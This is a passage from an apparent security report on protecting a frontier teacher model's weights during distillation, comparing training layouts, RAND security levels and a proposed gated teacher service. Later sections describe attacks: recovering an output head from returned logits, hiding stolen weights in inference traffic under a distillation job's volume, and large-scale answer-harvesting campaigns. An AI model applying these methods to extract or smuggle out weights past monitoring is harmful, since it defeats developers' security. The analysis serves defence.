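Separation is least efficient when both models are small. With two servers, DisaggKD has to put each model on its own server, and the run takes almost twice as long as when they share. A 32-billion-weight teacher and its 4-billion-weight student fit together on one server, but DisaggKD needs two. The fastest shared system, KDFlow, processed 2.7 times as much text per GPU as DisaggKD. In the slower Qwen3 run on eight servers, the student had to wait for the four copies of the teacher.

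Large teachers often can't share GPUs with the student because the weights fill the memory. Putting the teacher on separate GPUs can also save time, because it processes the next text while the student trains on the current one. On the Qwen3.5 pair, separation lowered peak memory per GPU from 76.1 GiB to 57.1 GiB for the trainer and 39.4 GiB for the teacher, and used one fewer server.

After 200 steps, the students' scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, differed between layouts by no more than between repeated runs of the same layout. These were short runs on one type of server, and the largest teacher had 560 billion weights. The results still suggest that a company would lose little speed by separating a frontier teacher from a much smaller student, and it might have to if the teacher is too large to share hardware with the student.

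DisaggKD has a natural place for a security boundary, between the teacher's servers and the trainer's, but doesn't enforce one. Both groups belong to the same job. They exchange data through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for fast transfers between cooperating GPUs, and the trainer reads a file that the teacher's servers wrote. To turn this into a teacher service, a company would need separate accounts for the two groups and a gateway between them that accepts only text and returns only the agreed signal.

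Reflection, an American developer of open models, uses a similar design, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report covers a model with 501 billion weights that combines two specialists, one for coding and reasoning and one for conversation and safety. In each training step, the student writes 4,096 answers, and the system assigns each one to a specialist, which acts as the teacher, according to its subject. Mathematics goes to the coding specialist and safety questions go to the other, while instruction-following tasks go to each half the time. The system then sends the teacher's hidden states to the trainer, which keeps a frozen copy of each teacher's output head and rebuilds the full logits in chunks.

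Reflection found that this took about as long as its own version of the sampled-token loss, which needs only one number per token from the teacher. So a company with a fast internal network may have no performance reason to limit what the teacher sends, and would have to do so deliberately to protect the teacher.

The merged model kept most of the specialists' ability. It scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where the coding specialist scored 77.7. On the programming test DeepSWE, it scored 40.2 and the specialist scored 43.4. The student therefore needs as much protection as its teachers, but on-policy training spreads its weights across more machines. Beam's distillation reuses Reflection's reinforcement-learning system, which copies the student's new weights from the trainer directly to the servers where the student writes its answers. For reinforcement learning,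 Reflection configured up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for running the model. A thief who could not reach the teachers' servers might still be able to steal a nearly equivalent model from the larger group of machines running the student.

### Running the teacher once and keeping its outputs

For off-policy training, the company can run the teacher as a single batch job inside the protected zone and save its text or its top-k logits. When the job ends, the servers can delete their copies of the teacher. Only a file of outputs goes to the trainer, so the people who train the student never need access to the weights.

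Reflection combined this layout with live teachers. Before on-policy training, it trained the student on ordinary data and on text generated by the two specialists. It found that the specialists' text was important for reaching the teachers' level but not sufficient, and that on-policy distillation closed the remaining gap. This result is weaker evidence than a full comparison, but exposure bias would explain it.

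The company also has to run the teacher again whenever it adds training data or switches to a better teacher. If it does this often, the batch job becomes nearly a permanent service. The output file also needs protection, since anyone who obtains it can train a student from it.

### Distilling from a teacher that is still training

The four layouts assume a finished teacher, but in codistillation the teacher and student train at the same time. Meta used this method for Llama 4, which it announced in April 2025 while the teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Behemoth has nearly two trillion weights, and its main student, Llama 4 Maverick, has about 400 billion.

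The method saves computation. When the teacher trains on a piece of text, it first predicts every token, which produces the logits a student needs, and then calculates how to change its weights. A student that trains on the same text can use those logits with almost no extra teacher computation. Meta needed additional teacher runs only for text it had added for the student. Meta's loss function also changed the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the real next token during training. Changing the balance makes sense while the teacher is still improving, though this is an inference about Meta's reasons.

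Codistillation doesn't necessarily create another copy of the teacher, because the cluster that trains the teacher already holds its weights and could send out only logits or hidden states. But the teacher cannot sit behind a service with read-only weights, because its weights change at every step. The company must also let data flow steadily out of the cluster where it is training its most valuable model. Saving the logits or hidden states and training the student later would remove this live connection but require a lot of storage. In its announcement, Meta explained how codistillation saved computation, but not how it placed the two models on its machines.

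### Apple's access to Gemini

When a partner distils the model, the teacher's weights may leave the developer's own data centres. Apple and Google made a multi-year agreement in January 2026 to base Apple's models on Gemini, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. The Information later reported, citing one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in Apple's own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models, some of which run on Apple devices. According to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, Gemini writes answers together with its reasoning, and these become training data for a smaller model. The Decoder's article summarises The Information's report and is not independent confirmation.

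"Complete access" could mean that Apple's engineers can read Gemini's weights, or that Gemini runs on locked-down servers in Apple's buildings, where engineers can request any output but cannot copy the model. The difference matters greatly for Google's security. In principle, an ordinary text interface would be enough to train on Gemini's answers and reasoning, without either arrangement.

Apple has confirmed part of this. At its developer conference in June 2026, it said it had developed its new models with Google using the technologies behind Gemini (Charlton, 2026, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*). Apple's research site describes five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google", but mentions neither distillation nor access to Gemini's weights. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, made the clearest statement, saying that Apple had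 "refined" four of the models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This confirms that Gemini was a teacher, but the outputs could have been text, probabilities or both.

Subramanya's remark did not cover the fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which is the most capable of Apple's server models. It runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud, under Apple's privacy system, Private Cloud Compute. MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* reports that Apple executives also told reporters the new Siri does not use the infrastructure that serves Google's own customers. These details concern how the finished models run and do not show where Gemini ran while Apple trained them.

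Apple trained its models on cloud TPUs, Google's own chips, so at least that part of the work probably took place in Google's data centres. There, Apple could have used Gemini's outputs without receiving a copy of the model. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that Apple's 20-billion-weight model, tested on a Mac, uses the same vocabulary of 262,144 tokens as Google's Gemma 3. A shared vocabulary makes it easy to compare a teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, so Apple may have used more than Gemini's text. But Gemma 3 is public, and Apple could have adopted its vocabulary for other reasons.

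Nachez, in *Siri AI*, says that dependence on a teacher during training is temporary, since Apple could choose a different teacher for its next generation. That is true of the products, but if Apple did receive Gemini's weights, Google remains exposed until Apple deletes every copy. Google would also have to rely on Apple's security and staff, as well as its own, to protect its frontier model.

### Which staff can reach the teacher

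In Apple and Google's arrangement, Google builds the teacher and Apple's foundation-model team builds the students. Developers have published much less about how they divide this work inside a single company. Reflection trained and tested its two specialists independently before merging them, and the best teachers for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash came from different fields and stages of development. Google's small open models come from its Gemma Team, but the Gemma 3 report does not identify the teacher, so it is unclear whether that team could read the teacher's weights. DeepSeek's account of scheduling teachers and Reflection's account of merging specialists cover GPUs, storage and data traffic, but not which employees can access the weights.

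The layout limits how far a company can separate the people who build the teacher from the people who train the student. If the models share GPUs, the people who train the student can also access the teacher's weights. If the company saves the teacher's outputs, the group that built the teacher can hand over a file and keep the weights to itself. On-policy distillation from a live teacher is harder to divide because the people who run it may want to change the teachers as the student improves, as DeepSeek does with V4.1-Flash. A teacher service could let them choose which model scores which text without giving them access to the weights, but the group that owns the teachers would have to add each new one to the service.

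## Can a student be trained through a sampling or logit interface alone?

Most forms of distillation can train a student through a sampling or logit interface alone, but a few need more from the teacher than text or probabilities. Two commercial services already train students through such an interface, although with small models or small datasets. The main difficulty at frontier scale is data volume, because the teacher's outputs over a long training run can take up far more space than its weights.

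### Tinker and Amazon Bedrock

Tinker is a commercial training service from the American company Thinking Machines. Customers run a program on their own computers that sends requests to models on the company's servers. The company's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the whole training loop. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts. The program sends these answers to the teacher in a `compute_logprobs` request and receives one log-probability per token. It uses these to calculate the sampled-token penalties, which it sends back to train the student.

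The training step is also a remote call. Thinking Machines' *Training and Sampling* shows that one request calculates the update and another applies it, so the customer's program handles only text and a few numbers per token. Because the teacher never has to calculate an update, the program reaches it through the same type of connection used to generate ordinary text.

In one illustration, a 235-billion-weight Qwen model scored a 4-billion-weight student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The larger model gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the final answer, which was also wrong, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

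The main experiment used an 8-billion-weight Qwen student that had already trained on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that training on teacher-written text alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. With newer 9-billion-weight models, Thinking Machines' *Distillation* reports a rise from about 65% to 76.7% in 200 steps.

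These results show that one number per token is enough to train a student remotely, but they are weak evidence about frontier teachers. In both experiments, the teacher was the same size as the student and was an open model that anyone can download, so nobody had a reason to attack the service for its weights.

Amazon Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, comes closer to distilling from a secret teacher. According to AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, the customer chooses a teacher and a student and supplies prompts, or gives access to logs of the teacher's earlier answers. Bedrock sometimes adds similar prompts of its own, has the teacher answer the prompts, and trains the student only on the resulting text. The customer can use the finished student but does not hold its weights. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that custom models are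 "managed and stored by AWS".

The teacher models available for distillation on Amazon Bedrock include Nova Premier, one of Amazon's own closed models, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* says that distillation from Anthropic's models is not currently available and gives no date for its return. Developers who supply models to Bedrock cannot access the AWS accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. One company can therefore distil another's model without receiving a copy, but the model's developer has to trust AWS with the weights.

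According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025), Bedrock's distilled models are up to 500% faster and 75% cheaper than the originals and lose less than 2% in accuracy on tasks such as answering questions from retrieved documents. These are the seller's figures for narrow tasks. Bedrock can add its own prompts to expand the training set to at most 15,000 prompt-answer pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, that is 15 million tokens, enough to specialise an already capable model but far too little to train one from scratch.

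Both services put the boundary between the provider and its customers. A frontier developer also has to separate the teacher from most of its own staff, and neither company's documentation covers that.

### What RAND recommends for access to weights

RAND sets out how staff and software should access the weights at each security level. The last column is an interpretation, because RAND did not write these rules for distillation.

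| Level | Access to the weights | Consequence for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the company logs it | The teacher can run inside the student's training job |
| SL2 | The relevant development team connects from the internal network with hardware security keys | The same, provided the company tracks the extra copy |
| SL3 | Nobody reads the weights directly, and staff use a restricted interface or an isolated network | The company needs a teacher service or an isolated training cluster |
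| SL4 | Every connection passes through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, and a hardware limit caps total output | The service can offer only a few fixed requests, with small answers |
| SL5 | Only production-critical uses may connect from outside | Students train on the isolated network |

The decisive change comes at SL3, for which RAND gives three alternatives. The first is a set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, the model accepts only text and returns only tokens or logits. Trusted researchers who fine-tune the model can also run a forward pass that returns the last layer's output and a backward pass that returns gradients, which are used to adjust the model. Distillation needs only the ordinary interface because it does not change the teacher.

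Interface functions need careful design. A program can extract all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight at a time. RAND also warns against letting users supply their own loss function, because an engineer could easily use it to extract the weights.

The second alternative lets researchers run any code next to the weights but limits how much data can leave, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. The third gives them free use of the weights on a network with no outside connections. RAND suggests limiting the second kind of access to 100 people and the third to 50, and letting only 20 people copy the weights.

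At SL4, the output limit covers every continuous connection to the protected weights, and RAND suggests capping output at 5% of the weights' size per year. The service should also alter its answers slightly, for example by adding noise to the log-probabilities. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes (GB) a month may leave the isolated network in any form. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Distillation is a good test of these views because it needs so much output.

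### How a teacher service would work

The following proposed design combines these recommendations with the kinds of request that Tinker accepts. It does not describe any company's system.

1. **Approval.** The team training the student applies for a job. It names the teacher and student, the signal it needs, the number of tokens, the place where the outputs will go and an end date. Two people approve the application, one of them from the security team. RAND already recommends this kind of double approval for changes to sensitive code.
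2. **Credentials.** The service issues a key that works only for this job and expires with it. In Tinker, one program can pass another a handle that identifies a model, but the handle carries no credentials, according to Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient*. Each program has to prove its own right to use the model.
3. **Requests.** The trainer can ask the teacher to write an answer, score a given text, or score it and list the k most likely tokens at each position. A gateway in front of the teacher's servers refuses everything else.
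4. **Budget.** The gateway counts tokens and bytes, and stops the job when it reaches the approved total.
5. **Logging.** For each request, the service records the job, the teacher's version, the size of the answer and a hash of the text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Staff can add to this log but not edit it.
6. **Storage.** The outputs go to an encrypted store that only this job's trainer can read. In on-policy training, the company can delete most of them after each update, because the student's next answers will differ. It may keep off-policy outputs for years to train many students, so they need longer protection.

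Tinker also accepts scoring requests in which a caller names any tokens and gets their probabilities, or has the server draw tokens at random from the teacher's distribution at each position. A company could leave out the first option, because the corrected top-k loss does not need it. The second would support the random sampling that Google used for Gemma 3. Tinker's server limits the size of such requests, measured as the length of the text times the number of tokens listed, and the gateway could apply the same rule.

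Internal distillation would also trigger the company's own monitoring. At SL3, RAND recommends that companies detect and block queries that look like distillation attempts, and limit how fast each set of credentials can use the model. Its example limit is 100 tokens per second, at which a job of 10 billion tokens would take more than three years. An approved job therefore needs its own limits, and the monitoring system needs to be configured for the traffic expected from it. The company should keep monitoring on for these jobs, since RAND advises against any separate interface that avoids it.

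A small experiment shows that detailed logging is practical. In *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD*, Nagesh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the networking company Calix merged six specialist telecom models into one student. For each of the student's 16,000 answers, they recorded which version of the student wrote it, compared hashes of the text the student wrote and the text the teacher scored, and found no mismatches. They kept these records to check that the training was correct, but a security team could also use them to reconstruct what left the service.

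### How much data the teacher sends

Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 terabyte (TB) in total. Its final hidden state has 7,168 numbers, as in DeepSeek-V3.1, and its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Each hidden-state number, logit and top-k score takes two bytes, while a token's identifier or a single log-probability takes four. The last column gives how many tokens would fit within 5% of the teacher's size, or 50 GB, which is RAND's suggested yearly limit at SL4. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

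| Signal | Bytes per token | For 10 billion tokens | For 1 trillion tokens | Tokens that fit in 50 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 40 GB | 4 TB | 12.5 billion |
| Token and its log-probability | 8 | 80 GB | 8 TB | 6.25 billion |
| Top-100 logits | 600 | 6 TB | 600 TB | 83 million |
| Final hidden state | 14,336 | 143 TB | 14.3 PB | 3.5 million |
| All logits | 256,000 | 2.56 PB | 256 PB | 195,000 |

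The format changes these figures somewhat. Tinker uses four bytes for each top-k score and four for the identifier, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.TopkPromptLogprobs*, so its top-100 lists would take 800 bytes. Shortening the list saves much more. With a 16-token list and the extra number for the corrected loss, the teacher sends about 100 bytes per token of text, or 1 TB for 10 billion tokens, which is still as much data as the teacher's weights.

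The two totals correspond roughly to two kinds of training. In Tinker's newer mathematics recipe, the student takes 200 steps with 512 prompts each and can write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. With four answers per prompt, as in the original experiment, the teacher would score at most 6.7 billion tokens. The trainer already has the text and needs only the log-probabilities, so the teacher would send at most 27 GB. Pre-training takes much more text. Yuan and colleagues used 1 trillion tokens just to repair their pruned DeepSeek model after the first cut.

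Published systems that send hidden states support the larger figures. DisaggKD sends them from separate teacher servers, and Tu and Dong calculate that each training step moves 34 GB from a 35-billion-weight teacher, which is about the size of the whole teacher at one byte per weight. In the much smaller telecom experiment, the teachers' hidden states took up 68 GB, compared with about 16 GB for their shared 8-billion-weight base model. The logits would have taken 1.5 TB.

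Even if the permitted answers reveal nothing about the weights, the volume of data allowed through the gateway determines how much a thief could take after breaking into it. A connection that can carry 6 TB of logits could carry the whole teacher six times, while one limited to 40 GB could carry only 4% of it. RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief could store each weight in four bits or take only part of the model. The yearly limit for this teacher would then fall to 5 GB, enough for 1.25 billion tokens of text or about 8 million top-100 lists.

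### Training outside or inside the protected zone

If the student trains outside the protected zone, the teacher's signal has to cross the zone's border, whereas if it trains inside, only the finished student has to leave. A student with 30 billion one-byte weights takes up 30 GB, however much text it trained on. Sending an outside trainer 7.5 billion tokens of text, 50 million top-100 lists or 2 million hidden states would also move 30 GB across the border.

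Training the student outside the protected zone lets its developers work on an ordinary cluster with ordinary software, and leaves little in the zone beyond the teacher and its gateway. The SL3 recommendations allow this, because certified functions have no limit on total output. At SL4, the suggested limit on total output would allow one or two on-policy runs per year that return a single log-probability per token. Training on top-100 logits would exceed it almost immediately, and even plain text at pre-training scale would exceed it 80 times over.

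Splitting the teacher across several protected sites, each with its own output limit, would raise the total output allowed. It would also weaken the protection, because an attacker who got into several sites could take a different part of the weights from each.

If the student is trained inside the teacher's security zone, the training signal no longer has to be limited. The student can learn from hidden states or all the logits, because these travel only over the zone's internal network. The company would still need to keep the teacher behind a service there, so that the student's training code can't access it directly.

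The zone also has to expand to include the trainer and, for on-policy training, the servers where the student generates its answers, so security teams would have to review much more software. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so many other packages, and that making them safe would take a very large effort.

Researchers outside the zone would still want loss curves, test scores and sample answers while the student trains, all of which are small. One of RAND's example output limits is 400 kilobytes per hour, enough for about 100,000 tokens of text.

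The finished student is harder to handle because its file is large and an insider could put some of the teacher's weights in it. Before release, the company could run a fixed set of tests on the file and check that it has the expected size and format. It could also require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each release, as RAND recommends for copies of the full weights. A 30 GB student would fit within the 50 GB of data allowed to leave an SL5 network each month, but a 100 GB student would not.

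For a teacher that needs SL4 protection or higher, training inside the zone is the better choice for anything beyond a small on-policy run. It costs more in hardware and staff, but only one file leaves the zone, which the company can inspect, and the training can use whichever loss works best.

### What a plain interface cannot provide

If the student starts as a pruned copy of the teacher, the company could run the pruning as a fixed job inside the zone, where a researcher submits a list of layers and widths to keep but no code. Choosing what to keep requires measurements of how much each part of the teacher contributes, which are short enough to leave the zone under a strict output limit. The pruned model should stay in the zone at least until distillation has repaired it. These recommendations are design reasoning, since the published pruning work used teachers whose weights were already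 public. Before releasing the student, the company would also have to determine how much of the teacher's original weights the student still contains after repair.

Methods that match the hidden states of earlier layers need thousands of numbers per token for each layer, so the student has to train inside the secure zone, though perhaps not throughout. Google DeepMind's two-stage students matched hidden states first and logits afterwards, so a company could run the first stage inside the zone and the second through the ordinary service. Nobody has tested this as a security measure, and the small gains from hidden states may not justify it.

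A trainer that receives final hidden states also needs the teacher's output head. In the example, the head has 917 million weights, about 0.09% of the teacher's total. RAND considers it unclear whether so small a part of a model needs protection. The volume of hidden states is the bigger problem for an outside trainer.

A company might try to hide the teacher's probabilities by calculating the loss inside the secure zone and returning only the negative gradient for each of the student's logits, but the trainer could recover them by adding the student's own probabilities to those values. The full-vocabulary loss therefore belongs inside the zone as well. Tu and Dong's DisaggKD and the telecom system both implement the necessary calculation, though neither puts a security boundary around the teacher. Nagesh and colleagues found that logits rebuilt from hidden states gave the same top token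 as the teacher's own logits at all 50 positions they tested.

If the teacher is still training, the company could save a copy of it at intervals and connect the service to the latest one. Tinker does this for customers' own models, with a single call that saves a model in training and opens it to requests. The copies add to the weights the company has to guard, so they should stay in the zone, and each should replace the previous one. If the student needs the teacher's outputs from every step, as in Meta's codistillation, it has to train inside the zone, either alongside the teacher or later from saved outputs.

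Logits are easy to compare only if the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. *EasyOPD* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that align different vocabularies, with a 7-billion-weight Qwen teacher and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as the student. The student's average score on four tests rose from 50.2 to between 51.7 and 53.5. A developer that trains both models can give them the same vocabulary. Otherwise, the teacher can grade the student's answers in writing, and the trainer can turn the grades into rewards, which requires only the teacher's text.

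A teacher service also protects less when the student is a near-copy of its teacher. Hugging Face describes how GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model to restore skills the model had lost in later training. Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2.5, to imitate the way it behaves when given an extra hint. In both cases, the people training the student already hold weights about as valuable as the teacher's, so the student's training cluster needs the strongest protection.

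## What could still leak through such an interface?

A teacher service that returns only text or probabilities keeps nearly all of the weights in place, but a user with enough logits can calculate the teacher's output head. An attacker who has taken over the teacher's server can also send out weights disguised as ordinary answers. The hardest leak to prevent is the copying of the teacher's ability by training another model on its answers. Limits that protect the weights do little to stop this, and a company may guard a file of saved answers much less carefully than the weights.

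### Calculating the output head

In the example teacher with 1 trillion weights, the output head computes 128,000 logits from the 7,168 numbers of the final hidden state. The logits for any text therefore lie in the same space of at most 7,168 dimensions.

For example, suppose a tiny model's hidden state has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output head gives "cup" the score h₁, "mug" the score h₂ and "vase" the score h₁ − 2h₂. If the hidden state is (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, as in the tea example. For another text they might be 3, 2 and −1. Someone who sees only these two lists can work out that the "vase" score always equals the "cup" score minus twice the "mug" score. They can use that rule in place of the output head without ever seeing a hidden state.

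Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this on real models. They collected the logits for many random prompts and counted the independent directions among them using singular value decomposition, a standard technique. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the width of its hidden state. The method's estimate was within one of the published width for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of the published 768, and the researchers showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

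The same calculation recovers the output head, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. An outsider can't determine the mixing, because a developer could mix the columns and compensate in earlier layers without changing the model's answers at all.

Commercial services returned only the probabilities of the top few tokens, but they let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this feature to reconstruct full lists of logits. For under $20, they recovered the complete output heads of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. For under $200, they found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that recovering its whole output head would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the work on its models in advance and confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI and Google then changed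 their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

A company's internal service may lack those changes, because its designers expect only colleagues to use it. If the example teacher returned all its logits, about 7,200 lists, one per token, would be enough. A single long answer would supply them, in 1.8 GB of data.

Little would leak this way, however, because the output head holds less than a thousandth of the example teacher's weights. In designs that send hidden states, the trainer receives the output head anyway.

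The calculation goes no further than the last layer. Simple algebra can undo the step from hidden state to logits because it is a single multiplication, but the layers below also involve attention, normalisation and other more complex steps. Researchers have extracted whole networks of a much simpler kind, but according to Carlini and colleagues those attacks do not scale to commercial language models. Many of them depend on changing the input by tiny amounts, whereas a language model accepts only whole tokens. Commercial models are also vastly larger and return numbers of limited precision. Carlini and colleagues warn that extensions of their method might recover more than the last layer.

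Top-k lists leak even less if the user cannot choose which tokens they contain. Each new token of text gives the user 100 numbers but adds 7,168 unknown ones, the hidden state at that position, so more text never gives enough equations to solve for the output head. This is not a complete proof, because users also learn that every token missing from a list scored lower than those on it. The interface should not let users name the tokens they want scored or shift the scores, because either feature could let them gather thousands of numbers about one position. The noise that RAND recommends adding to log-probabilities at SL4 would also help, by obscuring the pattern that the calculation relies on.

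### Weights disguised as ordinary answers

An attacker can calculate the output head without breaking in, but one who controls the server that runs the teacher is much more dangerous, because he can read all the weights there. If the network lets only answers out, he could try to send the weights out inside them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to limit what such an attacker could take. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

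One defence uses a second server to check the first. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company fixes the seed, the second server can rerun the calculation and see which token the model should have chosen. Even uncompromised servers occasionally disagree because their arithmetic differs slightly, so the check estimates how likely each token was to come from an uncompromised server. An attacker can leak data only through the small variation that the check has to tolerate.

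Rinberg and colleagues tested this check on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. With the largest, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. For example, if a service produced 1,000 GB of output a day, an attacker who controlled all of it could send out a 1 TB model in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days if the check limited him to at most 5 GB a day.

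The delay gives the company time to discover the break-in, and the stolen model may be out of date by the time the theft is complete. Theft is still possible, and the delay works only if the attacker does not control the checking server too. That server also needs the teacher's weights, so it is one more machine to guard, though the company can isolate it and run simpler software on it.

Filters that look for odd text are easy to run, but a capable attacker can evade them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would be a stronger check because they let a server prove that it ran the right model without anyone repeating the work. However, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that they would take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

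### Why volume limits are hard to set for distillation

Companies usually catch large thefts by watching for unusual volumes of outgoing data. A distillation job is authorized to move large amounts of data, so its normal traffic can hide stolen data. Suppose a job collects top-100 logits for 10 billion tokens over ten days, which comes to 6 TB, or 600 GB a day. An attacker who added only 10% to the traffic could send out the weights of a 1 TB teacher in 17 days. If the attacker first compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, as RAND advises companies to assume, this would take less than two days.

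The company also can't simply set the limit at the expected total, because the length of the student's answers changes as it learns in on-policy training, and runs crash and restart. Staff who see a job exceed its limit by 10% will probably raise the limit, and the company will soon loosen or drop one that stops legitimate work every week.

Exact accounting works better. When a trainer asks the teacher to score a text, the number of tokens in the request and the agreed signal fix the size of the answer. The gateway can calculate this size and refuse to send anything longer. An attacker then cannot add data to the traffic and has to replace genuine answers, and a second server can detect the replacement. The sizes of answers that the teacher writes itself are harder to predict, but the check by Rinberg and colleagues applies directly to those answers.

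A model reads text 3 to 10 times faster than it writes it, so checking a chatbot's answers takes much less compute than producing them. In a scoring job, the teacher only reads, so a full check would roughly double its work. A company could check a random sample instead. If 10 billion tokens make up 10 million answers and the second server checks 1% of them, an attacker who tampers with 1,000 answers (4 MB of text) has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding the sample entirely. This assumes that the check recognises tampered answers and that the attacker cannot predict the sample.

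False alarms could be a bigger problem. The paper's abstract gives the rate as below 1%, while the body gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to single tokens, a sample of 100 million tokens would produce up to a million false alarms at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. Staff could not check even 10,000 by hand, so the company would need to look for answers or servers with unusually many alarms.

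The 0.5% figure also comes from sampled text, and it may not apply to lists of probabilities, which contain far more numbers per token. If it did, the 6 TB job could leak 30 GB, nearly a third of a teacher compressed to 100 GB, while a text-only job of the same length could leak 0.2 GB. The corrected top-16 loss sends about a sixth as much data as a top-100 list, so it is more secure and needs less storage. Rounding the scores before they leave would also help, because honest machines would agree more often and the check could be stricter.

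Limits on how much data can pass through the interface help prevent theft of the teacher's weights because the weights are large. They help much less against theft of the teacher's abilities, since a useful set of its answers can be small.

### What outsiders have collected

In 2026 several developers described campaigns to collect their models' answers without permission, which the industry calls adversarial distillation. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an operation that began in July and sought its models' protected reasoning, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Google complained of a campaign against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI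 complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

| Model | Collector, according to the developer | Scale | What the collector wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, and grades for other answers |
| Claude | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| Claude | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding by AI agents, and tool use |
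| OpenAI models | People working for Moonshot AI, for a core part of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days, and 15,000 suspicious users in all | Protected reasoning |
| Gemini | Not named | Over 100,000 requests | Copying the model |

These are the developers' own counts and accusations. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, account data and similar evidence. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot. American security agencies made similar accusations in September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

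The campaigns show what companies with their own capable models think is worth collecting. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that the newest teacher is considerably more valuable than the previous one. The operation against OpenAI involved only 16,000 prompts on its two busiest days, a thousandth of the number of exchanges with Claude. Its organisers still used thousands of accounts, probably because the protected reasoning was much more valuable per token than ordinary answers.

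The campaigns in the table involve little data compared with a set of weights. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be 13 billion tokens, or 52 GB of text. That is almost exactly what RAND's suggested SL4 limit would let out of the example teacher in a year. An interface can therefore stay within a limit strict enough to protect the weights and still release as much text as the largest campaign in the table.

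Limiting each account's speed doesn't help much either. Even at RAND's example limit of 100 tokens per second, 24,000 accounts could together collect 16 billion tokens in under two hours.

### How developers defend against it

Because a single request may look harmless, Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, sent on a shared schedule or paid for in the same way. Blocking accounts one by one is not enough. According to the policy journal Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once while mixing its requests with unrelated traffic. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI now bans whole networks, totaling thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week.

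Developers have also made the answers less useful for training, mainly by replacing the reasoning with a summary. In October, Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. O'Shei, a blogger, objects that customers need the reasoning to notice when an AI agent goes wrong.

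These are large improvements, but the two figures measure different things, and neither measures how capable the distillers' models become. Distillers who collect less reasoning may still collect enough to train a capable model.

### How much does text alone transfer?

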